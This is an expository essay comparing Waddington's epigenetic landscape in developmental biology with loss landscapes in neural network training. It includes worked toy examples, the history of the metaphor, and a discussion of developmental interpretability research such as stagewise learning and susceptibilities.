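# Waddington's epigenetic landscape as a picture of loss landscapes and neural network training

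## Waddington's picture and the loss surface it is compared with

The epigenetic landscape is a picture of embryonic development that the British embryologist Conrad Hal Waddington (1905–1975) published in its best-known form in 1957. It shows a ball at the top of a hillside, in a valley that divides repeatedly on the way down, so the ball can finish in any of several hollows at the bottom. The ball stands for part of an embryo, though biologists today often treat it as a single cell. The hollows stand for finished tissues such as muscle, nerve or skin.

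Machine learning also uses the picture of a landscape. An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network makes small errors on a body of data. Researchers call the measure of error the loss, and they describe training as a descent over a loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of all the network's weights, for a given dataset and architecture (the fixed plan by which the weights combine). In the last few years, some researchers have compared this landscape with Waddington's and asked whether a network develops in anything like the way an embryo does. The answer may differ from one part of the picture to the next, so this section describes the parts first.

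### The hillside of 1957

Waddington's landscape developed from a series of earlier images. Allen (2015), in *Compelled by the Diagram*, traces the series from a 1935 photograph of a railway yard, where wagons roll over a hump and track switches sort them into sidings. In 1939 Waddington replaced the branching tracks with branching valleys, because a track switch suggests that a single gene controls each branching, and he wanted to show that all the genes together determine the course of development. He then used a painting of a river in 1940, rolling eggs in 1956, and a single ball in *The Strategy of the Genes* in 1957. The word "epigenetic" in the landscape's name comes from epigenesis, an old term for the gradual formation of an embryo. Biologists now mostly use "epigenetic" in a different sense, for heritable changes in gene activity that leave the DNA sequence unchanged.

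Fusco, Carrer and Serrelli (2014), in *The landscape metaphor in development*, describe the front view. A marble is about to roll down a tilted, moulded surface. The valleys are shallow and run together near the top, but further down they deepen and fan out, and the crests between them rise. The bottom edge has a row of depressions, one for each differentiated state the system could end in.

The forks represent a loss of potency, the range of tissues a piece of embryo can still form. The ball can reach every depression from the top, but its options narrow at each fork until only one depression is left. Embryologists of the time had seen this loss in grafting experiments. A region of the embryo called the organizer could make neighbouring tissue form different organs, but only while that tissue had what they called competence, which faded as development went on.

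The valley walls represent a developing system's tendency to return to its path after a disturbance. In a 1940 passage that Allen quotes, Waddington imagined a system that is knocked off its normal track but stays inside the valley, and so runs down the side until it reaches the track again. He called this property canalization. The crests between valleys rise on the way down, so a push that would have sent the ball into another valley early on would later send it only part of the way up a wall.

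Waddington supported both ideas with experiments, many of them on the fruit fly. In the chapter *The Role of Genes in the Epigenetic System*, Waddington (1956) reports that he had described the effects of some thirty genes on the fly's wing, and that one mutant copy of such a gene, paired with a normal one, usually leaves the wing looking normal. By contrast, heat shocks of three to five hours at 39 °C deformed the wing, and each kind of deformity had its own sensitive period, usually close to the time at which the matching mutant first begins to look abnormal. Waddington called such unstable moments "epigenetic crises". He also stressed that tissue rarely ends up halfway between two organs. In flies with the mutant gene *aristopedia*, a tuft on the antenna can grow into the end section of a leg, including the claws.

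These are good reasons to think that a developing organ resists small disturbances most of the time but gives way to them at a few points. However, none of the experiments measured the height of the landscape. Waddington drew the surface by intuition. He added a second view from behind, in which ropes that stand for gene products pull the surface into shape, but he gave no rule for calculating its shape. Biologists have since disagreed about what the ball and the axes stand for.

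### A surface with two basins

Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change according to a rule, can make the picture exact. A surface with only two low points is enough to introduce the theory's terms.

Suppose that two numbers, x and y, describe a system completely. They might be the amounts of two gene products in a cell. The state space is the plane of all possible pairs (x, y). Give each point of the plane a height

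V(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + y²/2

and let the system move downhill, at a speed equal to the steepness of the slope. Then x changes at the rate x − x³ and y at the rate −y. A height function whose downhill slope gives the motion in this way is a potential.

The motion stops where both rates are zero, at the points (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The two outer points lie at the bottom of hollows, at height −1/4. Nearby states return to them, so they are attractors. Every state with a positive x ends at (1, 0), so the right half of the plane is the basin of that attractor, and the left half is the basin of the other. The line x = 0, which divides the basins, is the separatrix. A state on that line slides to (0, 0) and stays there, but the smallest push to either side sends it to the hollow on that side. The point (0, 0) is called a saddle because it attracts along one direction and repels along another.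 It is also the lowest point of the ridge, so a system at the bottom of either hollow would have to climb at least 1/4 to cross into the other.

Biologists who model cell fate use this correspondence directly. In *Quantifying cell transitions in C. elegans with data-fitted landscape models*, a study of worm cells, each attractor of the potential is a stable fate, and the saddles are the low points of the barriers between fates. *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model* matches Waddington's ridges to separatrices and explains canalization by the depth and width of each valley.

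Replacing x²/2 in the formula with a·x²/2 lets it describe the forks. Here a is a control parameter, a number set from outside. When a is negative, the surface has a single hollow, centred on x = 0. As a rises through zero, the bottom of the hollow flattens and then becomes a saddle, and two new attractors move away from it, to x = √a and x = −√a. A bifurcation is a qualitative change of this kind in a system's rest points or in the routes between them. Slices across Waddington's hillside, taken farther and farther from the top, would show the same sequence: one trough, then a trough with a flat floor, then two troughs with a ridge between them.

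The ground in Waddington's landscape keeps sloping downward through a fork, so a ball cannot come to rest there, whereas a saddle is a rest point, and descent slows almost to nothing near it. Saying that a fork in development corresponds to a saddle in training therefore adds a rest point that is not in Waddington's drawing.

### Training on the same surface

The surface with two hollows can also be the loss of a very small network. Let the network receive the input 1 and produce two outputs. It makes the first by multiplying the input by a weight w and then by the same w again, and the correct answer is 1. It makes the second by multiplying the input once by another weight v, and the correct answer is 0. Score the errors by the formula

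loss = (w² − 1)²/4 + v²/2

and the result is the height V from above with w in place of x and v in place of y, raised by 1/4 so that a perfect score is zero.

Training begins at randomly chosen weights, say w = 0.1 and v = 1, where the loss is about 0.745. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At these weights it is (−0.099, 1). Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiple of 0.1, the new weights are about 0.11 and 0.9, and the loss falls to about 0.649. Many such steps bring the weights close to (1, 0). If w had started at −0.1, they would have approached (−1, 0). As the multiple is made smaller, the path approaches gradient flow, the continuous downhill motion of the previous example.

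Real networks are trained on far too much data to compute an exact gradient at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step goes only roughly downhill. Engineers also save copies of the weights at intervals. These copies, called checkpoints, record points along the network's path across the loss surface.

Even this toy example differs from Waddington's picture of the embryo, in which different hollows hold different tissues. The weights w = 1 and w = −1 lie in different basins, but the network computes the same function with either weight, giving the output 1, because it uses w twice.

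The same principle applies to a more realistic model, though the formula is different. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with about three million weights, tiny by current standards, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The loss at each position in a text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average of these losses over all positions and texts is the height of the surface at the model's current weights. This surface has about three million horizontal directions instead of two.

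The essay *The Loss Landscape* describes the everyday version of this picture, in which map position stands for the weights, altitude for the loss and slope for the gradient. It adds that the landscape "isn't really a metaphor", since the surface exists as a mathematical object. That is correct, but the essay gives two reservations. The first is that one must say which data define the surface, because it changes at every step if the loss is computed on a single batch and stays fixed if it is computed on the whole training set. The second is that intuitions from hill-walking fail in high dimensions, where it is hard to separate two points with a barrier. If so, the ridges are the part of Waddington's drawing least likely to carry over to loss surfaces, because a ridge separates two valleys only if there is no way round it.

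### How researchers have put the comparison

Jesse Hoogland, a researcher at Timaeus, made the comparison in a February 2024 talk, *Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks*. Hoogland (2024) argued that networks learn in distinct stages, and that the milestones between stages are geometric structures that lead a network from an initial "pluripotent" state to a final "differentiated" form. A pluripotent cell can still become any tissue of the body.

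Hoogland and colleagues open their paper, circulated the same month, by comparing cells with neural networks. Both have many variables and complicated dynamics. No two cells are exactly alike, and no two training runs follow the same path, because the initial weights and the batches are random. Cells of one type still pass through the same recognizable stages, and the researchers ask whether networks do too.

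The team trained the language model and a much smaller network that solves linear regression problems. At a series of checkpoints, they estimated the local learning coefficient, a measure of degeneracy, which is the freedom to change the weights slightly without changing the loss. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the curve of this coefficient levelled off, which divided the language model's training into five stages. They also reduced the networks' outputs to three dimensions and traced their path through training. At some of the boundaries, the path turned sharply or curved as if orbiting a fixed point. They took these turning points as evidence for "a simple macroscopic developmental landscape in the sense of Waddington".

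That reading is generous. The first version of the paper relied on one training run of the language model, though the later version reports similar divisions for runs with different random starts. More important, the finding concerns stages that successive runs share, which in Waddington's terms are landmarks along a single valley. It does not show a fork, where networks trained in the same way develop into different types, and without forks "differentiated" means little more than "structured".

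The retitled version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), claims less about embryos than the earlier version did, and what it claims is easier to check. It drops the opening passage about cells and cites Waddington alongside the mathematician René Thom to support the general point that degeneracy in the local shape of a potential can produce development in stages. It treats training as a stochastic dynamical system whose "governing potential" is the population loss, the average loss over the whole distribution from which the data come.

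Forks are central to a slightly earlier paper, *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks* (2023). A Hopfield network stores patterns as memories and, when given an incomplete pattern, settles into one of them. In the generalized networks of this study, learning went through a sequence of "splits" in the space of memories, and the study examined smaller subsystems to try to make the analogy a rigorous equivalence. Each memory within a network corresponds to a ball, so many balls roll at once, whereas for Hoogland the ball is the whole network. Although both comparisons use Waddington's landscape, evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

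In the table, the ball stands for the whole network, and each correspondence is a claim to test. The entries for the ball and height restate the definition of the loss landscape. The entries for the top and foot of the slope follow Hoogland's talk, and the entry for the ropes follows the later paper's idea that the population loss encodes the data distribution. The remaining entries come from extending the analogy to the other parts of Waddington's picture.

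| Part of the drawing | In the embryo | Proposed counterpart in training | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | State of a developing cell or tissue | Current weights of the network | A point in weight space captures how far the network has developed |
| Height | Developmental potential | Loss | The slope of the loss accounts for the motion |
| Top of the slope | Pluripotent cell | Network with random initial weights | The untrained network could still become any of several distinct trained networks |
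| Valley | Normal path of development | Region of low loss | Disturbed weights come back to the same route |
| Ridge | Barrier between fates | Higher loss between two regions | No low-loss path leads round it |
| Fork | Juncture at which tissue can go either way | Saddle | A small push there changes what the network finally computes |
| Ropes under the surface | Gene products | Training data, together with the architecture | A change in the data reshapes the surface in a way one can trace |
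| Hollow at the foot | Differentiated tissue | Trained network | Different hollows hold networks that behave differently |

### A surface one can compute and a surface one must infer

Unlike the height of Waddington's landscape, the training loss can be computed at any point of weight space by anyone who has the architecture and the data, even at points that no training run has visited. In the toy network, for example, the weights (0.5, 0) give a loss of about 0.14. The population loss can only be estimated from a held-out sample, since nobody has the whole distribution of possible texts. Computing the loss at chosen points is still far from knowing the shape of the whole surface. Hoogland and colleagues caution that a random low-dimensional slice through a loss landscape will very probably look like a plain quadratic surface and miss the degenerate directions.

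For a cell there is no such formula. Biologists observe how the amounts of gene products change and have to infer the height from those changes. This is simple with a single gene. *Drawing a Waddington landscape to capture dynamic epigenetics* (2016) explains that the landscape is then the negative integral of the rate of change. A gene product that changes at the rate x − x³ has the landscape x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has the two hollows described above. With more genes this is harder, and the result depends on the method. *A deterministic map of Waddington's epigenetic landscape for cell fate specification* starts from equations for two genes that each repress the other and activate themselves. It then computes a quasi-potential, which is a height constructed for a system whose motion does not exactly follow the slope of any potential.

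Another method derives the surface from how much time the system spends in each state. Once a noisy system has settled into a steady distribution, the negative logarithm of that distribution gives the height of the surface, which is low where states are common and high where they are rare. *Learning the Energy Landscapes of Dynamical Systems via Energetic Variational Optimal Transport* (2026) computes this surface for a small gene circuit with positive feedback and tries to recover it from trajectories. The recovery succeeded when the data combined two trajectories that started near different states. The accuracy of an inferred landscape thus depends on which states the data cover, and a biologist who has sampled only one valley may know little about the next.

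The axes of Waddington's landscape are uncertain as well. Vittadello, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a mathematical framework for modelling cell fate dynamics*, note that researchers can now reconstruct landscapes from measurements of RNA in single cells. But these reconstructions usually start by reducing thousands of genes to a few dimensions, which may lose some of the dynamics. RNA is also only part of what determines a cell's fate, along with the packing of its DNA and the stiffness or chemistry of its surroundings. For a network trained by plain SGD, by contrast, the weights are the complete list of coordinates.

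The two landscapes also differ in whether the height or the motion comes first. In training, the engineer chooses the loss, and the optimizer computes each step from its slope. In a cell, the chemistry produces the motion, and a theorist constructs the height afterwards. This isn't always possible. Fusco and colleagues point out that any ordinary landscape can be treated as a dynamical system, but many dynamical systems, including most real physical ones, have no potential.

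## How biologists have read and disputed the picture

Waddington wanted to illustrate what genes do in an embryo, and he changed the drawing several times before it became a ball on a hill. Later biologists gave the picture other meanings, some of which are incompatible.

### From gene curves to a hillside

The landscape began as a graph on which geneticists of the 1930s plotted a gene's effect against time, with a separate curve for each dose. Fagan (2013), in *Genes and Development*, describes how Waddington added branch points to these curves at steps where the presence or absence of one gene product changes the outcome, such as the colour of a fruit fly's eye. Several genes usually act on the same pathway, so the branches multiplied. When he turned the lines into valleys in 1939, the valley floor represented the course of a process such as pigment formation, and the picture did not yet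 include a cell or a ball.

The idea of a landscape came from evolutionary theory. In 1932 Sewall Wright published a "fitness landscape", in which height measures how well organisms of a given make-up survive and reproduce. According to Fusco and colleagues, the idea reached Waddington through the biochemist Joseph Needham. Wright drew his landscape to illustrate a mathematical model, though generations of biologists used it without the mathematics. Waddington based his on experiments on embryos, and more mathematical researchers later supplied equations. Disputes about his landscape are hard to settle by going back to his books, partly because the books contain no formula defining what each axis stands for.

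Nerlich (2019) recounts in *From epigenetic landscapes to epigenetic pancakes* that Waddington commissioned the 1940 river painting from a friend, the artist John Piper. Allen finds the river a poor fit for canalization, because water does not climb out of its bed and run back. But a river flows down all its branches at once, as an embryo makes nerve, muscle and skin at the same time. The 1957 drawing shows recovery from a disturbance better than the river did, but it shows the embryo as a whole less well because its single ball can take only one branch.

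### Eclipse and return

In the 1960s biologists found a more concrete model of gene regulation in the operon, a group of neighbouring bacterial genes that the cell switches on or off together. As they applied this model to development, the landscape diagrams lost importance. Waddington was still corresponding with René Thom in that decade, and Briscoe Lab's *The Dynamics of Cell Fate Specification In The Single Cell Era* (2024) credits their exchange with revealing the link between the valleys and the mathematics of bifurcations. Nerlich adds that, of the three best-known drawings, only the front view with the ball became popular. Readers largely forgot the river and the ropes, so many must have seen the surface without the ropes, which explain its shape.

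The landscape did not fall entirely out of use. Baedke (2013), in *The epigenetic landscape in the course of time*, surveys landscape images across stem-cell biology, developmental psychology and cultural anthropology, and argues that Waddington's influence is much broader than biologists usually recognize. Baedke classifies these later uses by the roles Waddington gave his own images, especially in building models and forming theories. Fagan's account gives examples. Waddington used the landscape as a "conceptual laboratory" in which he could imagine a steeper valley and ask what it would mean for evolution. Stem-cell researchers use it as a backdrop for sorting their experiments and as a chart that pairs a cell's remaining potential with its pattern of gene activity, and none of these uses requires the landscape's height to be measured.

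Stem-cell research brought the landscape back into leading journals, but in an altered form. Waddington let the surface change shape as genes evolve. Fagan observes that stem-cell biologists mostly treat it as a fixed background and leave out the ropes.

Measurements of RNA in single cells then encouraged the fixed view. The usual methods destroy the cell, so each cell yields one snapshot. In its essay, the Briscoe Lab complains that researchers have more data than ever about cell states but are losing sight of how cells move between them. The lab also objects that current methods often treat time as just another dimension, although development has a direction and earlier events cause later ones.

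### What the ball stands for

Most readers today think the ball represents a cell. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Epigenetic Landscape*, for example, describes ridges and valleys that a cell can travel through on its way to a final tissue type. In *On phenotypic variation and Waddington's Landscape*, Mani attributes this reading to Francis Crick and says that Waddington's ball represented the whole embryo.

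Fagan's reading is more cautious and better supported by Waddington's text. In 1957 Waddington wrote only of "something, such as a ball", which at the top of the slope stands for a fertilized egg or a portion of one. He did not specify what it stands for further down. In 1956 he had used points along the top edge to represent different regions of the egg's cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus. This suggests that the ball stands for part of an embryo. Fagan concludes that Waddington's subject was the set of pathways, and that he left vague what moves along them.

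The forks are hard to explain if the ball stands for a whole embryo, because an embryo needs both nerve and muscle. Mani asks what the alternative basins would then be. They might be alternative body forms, such as a fly with normal wings and a fly with deformed ones, but then the basins no longer stand for tissues. The forks fit well if the ball stands for a single cell. However, cells signal to their neighbours as they differentiate, so the surface under one ball depends on where the other balls are.

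Biologists also disagree about what is stable. Waddington applied "equilibrium" to a track as a whole and denied that the points along it are resting states. Stem-cell biologists treat the points as cell states that are themselves more or less stable. Fusco and colleagues discuss a drawing by Enver and colleagues (2009) that puts shallow hollows along the valleys, because researchers had observed intermediate cell types that persist for a while during differentiation. That evidence counts against Waddington's smooth valley floor. It also raises the question of how a cell leaves a hollow, since a ball would need random jostling or a change in the surface to get out.

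### Whether time is an axis

Fagan reads the axis running towards the viewer as time, the left-to-right axis as phenotype (the observable character of the tissue) arranged by similarity, and height as the order of development. Jonathan Slack read the drawing differently in *Timeline* (2002), a review of Waddington's life and work. Fusco and colleagues report that he took the axes to be the concentrations of all the substances, or all the gene products, in the cell. On this reading, balls take different paths because of inducing signals, which Waddington did not draw and which affect a cell only while it is still uphill and competent to respond.

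Waddington's own writing partly supports both Fagan and Slack. He tilted the surface so that later states lie lower than earlier ones, which favours Fagan's reading. He also knew that a rigorous version would need one dimension for every trait, with each point a complete description of the developing system, which is much closer to Slack's.

A small calculation shows what depends on the choice. Let x be the phenotype and t the time, and give the hillside the height

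H(x, t) = x⁴/4 − t·x²/2 − c·t

where the positive number c sets the tilt. Here t plays the part of the control parameter a in the earlier example: the valley forks at t = 0, and from then on the two floors lie at x = √t and x = −√t, with the ridge at x = 0. Suppose that the slope moves the ball in both directions. The ball then advances along the time axis at the rate c + x²/2. On the ridge this rate is c, but on either valley floor it is c + t/2. Time would pass faster in the valleys than on the ridge, which makes no sense if t is the time on a clock.

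If time is an axis, the ball must therefore move forward at a fixed rate, and the slope can govern only its sideways motion. The ball can never stop or turn back. Slack's axes do not include time, which instead passes as the ball moves. The ball can then rest in a hollow, and a strong enough push can return it to a state it has left.

### Whether development runs one way

Fagan lists three formal properties of the landscape: one-way development, several separate end states from a single start, and branching tracks that resist disturbance. By Fagan's account, the first two rest on observations that go back to Aristotle, and the third on twentieth-century experiments in which embryologists disturbed embryos or added and removed outside factors at particular times. But experimenters can now reverse development by returning mature cells to a pluripotent state, and Enver and colleagues held that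 a cell must also be able to move backward or in alternative directions.

A defender can reply that a slope only makes the upward journey harder, and stem-cell biologists do draw reprogramming as an arrow that climbs back up the hill. This reply depends on Slack's axes, since on Fagan's a climb would mean going back in time. Even on Slack's axes, the hillside fairly represents the effort that reversal takes but is probably a poor guide to the route. Fagan warns that biologists have no good reason to assume that reprogramming is development in reverse, and a landscape that Wang and colleagues computed in 2011, which Fusco and colleagues describe, has different paths for the two directions.

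Nerlich quotes Rajagopal and Stanger (2016), who explain the ropes as gene actions that evolution selected so that embryos of a species develop in a reliable, stereotyped way. This gives a reason to expect a firm downhill course in an embryo, but no reason to expect one in adult tissue repairing an injury or in cells in a dish.

### Two meanings of "epigenetic"

Waddington introduced the term "epigenetics" in 1942. Deichmann (2016) quotes his definition in *Epigenetics*: the "whole complex of developmental processes" between genotype and phenotype. In Nerlich's account, David Nanney later applied the word to cellular memory, and Robin Holliday then made heritability a necessary part of its meaning. Some later accounts attribute this newer meaning to Waddington himself. Nerlich cites a 2017 review of chicken studies that credited Waddington with a definition about stably heritable traits and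 unaltered DNA. The geneticist John Greally recognized this as a misattribution.

Pisco, Fouquier d'Hérouël and Huang (2016), in *Conceptual Confusion*, separate "conceptual" epigenetics, in Waddington's sense, from "molecular" epigenetics, the study of chemical marks on DNA and on the proteins that package it. The distinction matters for the landscape because some stem-cell researchers attribute its slope to these marks. In their account, marks accumulate as a cell matures, so a cell further down the slope has more to erase on the way back up. Pisco and colleagues doubt that the marks can explain cell types by themselves, since they are reversible and not specific to particular genes. They attribute a cell's memory to the attractors of its gene network, which are self-sustaining patterns of gene activity. On this view, the network accounts for the valleys, and the marks may add a further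 layer of control.

### Which systems have a landscape

Pisco and colleagues claim that the epigenetic landscape is more than a metaphor because it has a mathematical foundation. In *Bistability, Bifurcations, and Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, Ferrell (2012) also calls it more than a metaphor, but he objects that a valley can vanish instead of dividing. Fusco and colleagues argue for a limit to such claims, based on what a landscape is.

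They define a landscape as a function that assigns one number, the height, to each combination of its variables. An ordinary surface always yields a dynamical system in which the state moves down the slope. To go the other way, one starts with a rule of motion, which gives an arrow at every point of the state space, and looks for a surface whose slopes match all the arrows. For many rules no such surface exists. The simplest example is a system that cycles forever through the same states, since a ball that always rolls downhill cannot return to where it started.

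Biologists who draw a landscape for such a system have to show motion that doesn't follow the slope. Fusco and colleagues describe published surfaces on which balls leave a pit, avoid the steepest path or roll uphill, and others with arrows that point against the slope. Even where a true potential exists, intuitions about gravity mislead readers. A marble speeds up on a steady slope, but the state of a system with a potential moves down the same slope at a constant rate and stops at the bottom without overshooting.

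They also find the second drawing of 1957 less accurate than the first. The ropes stand for gene products, but the amounts of those products should already be coordinates of the surface. The same quantities therefore appear twice, as the position of the ball and as the force that shapes the ground.

To decide whether the landscape is a model or a metaphor, Fusco and colleagues ask how far researchers can investigate a representation on its own and learn something new about the thing it represents. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree and place the developmental landscapes they examined towards the metaphor end, because researchers get their results from the equations and use the surface to illustrate them. In *Leaping from Waddington's landscape*, Fagan (2013) makes a related objection, calling the leap from the landscape to a dynamical theory of stem cells premature, while accepting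 that experiments on stem cells have advanced faster than understanding.

### The choices that training requires

Anyone who applies the picture to neural networks has to choose among these readings. In Hoogland's version the ball is the whole network, like the whole embryo in Mani's, and the forks raise the same difficulty. A fork would separate one training run from another, but could not show one part of a network becoming different from the rest. To show something like cells becoming nerve or muscle, the ball has to be smaller, such as a single unit of the network. The surface under that unit then changes as the other units learn, just as a cell's surroundings change with its neighbours.

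The loss landscape has one axis for each weight, which matches Slack's reading. The objection about the ropes does not apply to this landscape, because the training data shape the surface but are not among its coordinates.

The graph that engineers look at most often plots the loss against the number of training steps. Its curve can look like Waddington's hillside in profile, so it is easy to confuse with the loss landscape, but the landscape has no time axis and the slope of the curve does not drive the training. If an engineer cuts the step size almost to zero, the curve goes flat even though the network may be at a point where the loss surface is steep. A plateau in a graph over time, including the curves that Hoogland and colleagues used to mark their stages, therefore does not establish that the loss surface is flat there.

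## What shapes the surface: genes, training data and architecture

In Waddington's second drawing of 1957, ropes tied to pegs in the ground pull the surface into shape. The pegs are genes and the ropes are their products. Fusco and colleagues explain that the knots between the ropes are interactions between those products. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) add in *The Genomic Code* that many genes pull on any one spot of the surface and a single gene pulls on many spots. Removing one peg can therefore move a large part of the surface, or hardly any of it if the other ropes hold it in place.

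Biologists now describe the ropes as a gene regulatory network, which specifies how strongly each gene product raises or lowers the activity of each gene. Signals from outside the cell act as further inputs. A network of one gene is enough to show how a change can have a large effect or none. Let x be the amount of the gene's product, and let it change at the rate

F(a·x + s) − x

Here a is how strongly the product activates its own gene, s is an outside signal, and −x is the loss of product through decay. F is a switch that equals 1 when its input is above 1 and 0 otherwise.

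With a = 1.5 and no signal, the cell can rest at x = 0 (off) or x = 1 (on), and the boundary between the two basins lies at about 0.67. A mutation that lowers a to 1.2 moves the boundary to about 0.83 but leaves both resting states where they were, so a biologist would notice nothing until something disturbed the cell. If a falls to 0.9, the valley at x = 1 disappears. With a back at 1.5, a signal of 1.2 removes the valley at x = 0 instead, and every cell switches on. In a network of many genes, each gene has a similar rule, with a separate strength for each product that acts on it.

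The activity of most real genes responds by degrees and fluctuates at random. The *lac* genes of the bacterium *E. coli* are active only when glucose is absent and lactose is present, but Mitchell and Cheney call this on-or-off behaviour unusual.

### A surface computed from gene expression

To calculate the sheet's height from such a network, a biologist would need the strength of every interaction, and nobody has measured them all. Taherian Fard, Srihari and colleagues (2016), in *Not just a colourful metaphor*, used correlations instead. They built a Hopfield network with one node for each gene. Unlike the generalized Hopfield networks whose memories split during learning, this one did not have to learn its weights step by step. The weight between two genes is simply the correlation of their activity across all the samples, and each gene in a sample takes the value −1, 0 or 1 for low,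 middling or high activity. The height of a sample is

E = −½ Σ w_ij H_i H_j

where H_i is the value of gene i, w_ij is the weight between genes i and j, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different genes. The energy E is low when genes that usually rise together are both high or both low, and high when they disagree.

The team applied this to twelve sets of measurements taken over time. One set followed human embryonic stem cells through four groups of samples, using the 3,753 most variable measurements of gene activity from each sample. The energy began at about −1.32 million, rose to −0.76 million and then −0.60 million in the intermediate groups, and fell to −3.31 million in the differentiated cells. In all twelve sets, energy was low at the start and end and higher in between. The researchers also scrambled some of the gene values at random. The energies of the first and last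 groups differed clearly from those of the scrambled networks, while those of the intermediate groups were closer to them. The researchers concluded that the end states are attractors and the intermediate states are hills.

The arc is weaker evidence for a hill than it seems. Suppose two genes rise steadily together, from low to middling to high. Their correlation is 1, and the formula gives energies of −1, 0 and −1. The middle sample has the highest energy even though nothing held the cell back or pushed it over a ridge. Taherian Fard and colleagues selected the genes that varied most over time, and many of these probably rose or fell steadily, so the method could produce at least part of the arc by itself. The scrambling test does not rule this out, because a sample with many middling values has an energy near zero anyway.

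The researchers do not treat energy, the height of their surface, as the likelihood of a state, or the scrambling results as a measure of how hard it would be for a cell to leave an attractor. They also point out that, unlike Waddington's landscape, their surface is static because the weights never change, and their cells start in a hollow instead of at the top of a slope. Still, the method uses only gene expression data and offers a way to compare samples on one surface. Other researchers have used Hopfield networks to study partly reprogrammed cells and subtypes of cancer.

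### Training examples as ropes

In training, the engineer knows every rope. Suppose that a network has one weight w and multiplies its input by it. Example i has the input x_i and the correct answer y_i, called the target, and it makes up a share p_i of the training data. The loss is then

L(w) = ½ Σ p_i (w x_i − y_i)²

Each example contributes its own valley, lowest at the weight that would fit that example perfectly, and the loss landscape is the weighted sum of these valleys. Multiplying out the squares gives a single valley

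L(w) = ½ A (w − w*)² + constant

with A = Σ p_i x_i² and w* = Σ p_i x_i y_i / A. The number A sets the steepness of the walls and depends only on the inputs and their shares. The floor lies at w*, which depends on the targets as well.

Suppose two examples have equal shares, one with input 1 and target 1, the other with input 2 and target 0. Then A is 2.5 and the floor lies at w = 0.2, between the weight of 1 that fits the first example and the weight of 0 that fits the second. Changing the second target from 0 to 2 moves the floor to w = 1 but leaves A at 2.5. If the second target stays at 0 and the second input changes from 2 to 3, A doubles to 5 and the floor moves to w = 0.1. An example with input 0 is like a slack rope, because it raises or lowers the whole surface without changing its shape.

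The effect of the shares depends on whether the examples agree. In the original pair they disagree, and raising the first example's share to 0.8 moves the floor from 0.2 to 0.5. If the second target is 2 instead, a weight of 1 fits both examples. The same change in shares then leaves the floor at 1 and only makes the walls less steep, lowering A from 2.5 to 1.6. Changing the mixture of a dataset can therefore alter a valley's shape without moving its lowest point when the examples agree.

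Waddington's ropes are tied to one another, but this formula just adds up the contributions of the training examples. For any fixed setting of the weights, each example therefore adds the same height whatever the other examples are. The examples still affect one another's predictions during training because they all change the same weights. How they do so depends on the network's architecture.

### Architecture, loss function and regularisation

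The geometry of a loss landscape depends on the network's architecture as well as its training data. With the two agreeing examples above, the loss is 1.25(w − 1)², which has one hollow. If the architecture changes so that the network multiplies its input by w² instead of w, the same data give 1.25(w² − 1)², which has two hollows, at 1 and −1, like the surface of the earlier toy network. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, a podcast interview with Jesse Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, leaves out architecture. The host presents the core premise of their theory as the claim that training data determine the landscape's geometry.

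The loss function also shapes the surface. For the two disagreeing examples, squared errors put the floor at w = 0.2. If the engineer adds up the sizes of the errors without squaring them, the floor moves to w = 0, which fits the second example exactly but does not fit the first at all. The walls become straight lines with a kink at the bottom.

Regularisation adds a penalty that does not depend on the data, usually to keep the weights small. Adding ½λw² to the loss works like a rope that always pulls w towards zero. With λ = 2.5, the penalty moves the floor for the two agreeing examples from w = 1 to w = 0.5 and doubles the steepness of the walls. Training then descends the sum of the loss and the penalty, so the loss landscape is only part of the surface.

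*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying what goes on in AI models, lists training data, loss functions, architectures and optimisation dynamics as influences that shape a model over time. In Waddington's picture, the optimisation dynamics affect how the ball moves rather than the shape of the surface, since a different optimiser takes a different path over the same surface.

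### Measuring what the data shape

An influence function measures how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. In the one-weight network, an example's influence is its pull at the floor divided by the steepness A. For the two disagreeing examples, the floor's position, 0.2, increases by 0.32 per unit of extra weight on the first example and decreases by 0.32 per unit on the second. The two influences cancel because the pulls balance at the floor.

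Dividing by the steepness breaks down along flat directions, where the steepness is zero, and large networks have many of these. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use a broader quantity called a susceptibility, which includes one form of influence function as a special case. It measures how some chosen feature of the network would respond to a small change in the data. The researchers estimate it without retraining:

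1. They start from the trained weights and take many random steps nearby, in a way that favours weights with low loss.
2. At each step they record how much the overall loss rises when only one component varies, such as an attention head (a unit that gathers information from earlier tokens).
3. They also record how the loss on one particular token, in its context, differs from the average loss.
4. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of the two records. It is negative if changes to the head that harm the network overall also tend to make that token harder to predict.

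A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, which the team calls expression, and a positive value suggests that the head hinders that prediction, which they call suppression.

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the small language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each, and the researchers looked for the main patterns in a large table of tokens and heads. The strongest pattern accounted for over 95% of the variation in each layer. It was common to all the heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second accounted for less than 2%, but it distinguished the heads of the induction circuit, which earlier work had identified by other means. This circuit helps the model continue repeated sequences. After "the cat" has appeared once, for example, it helps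 to predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. The result held in all four training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers acknowledge that they do not understand well how the settings of the random sampling affect the estimates.

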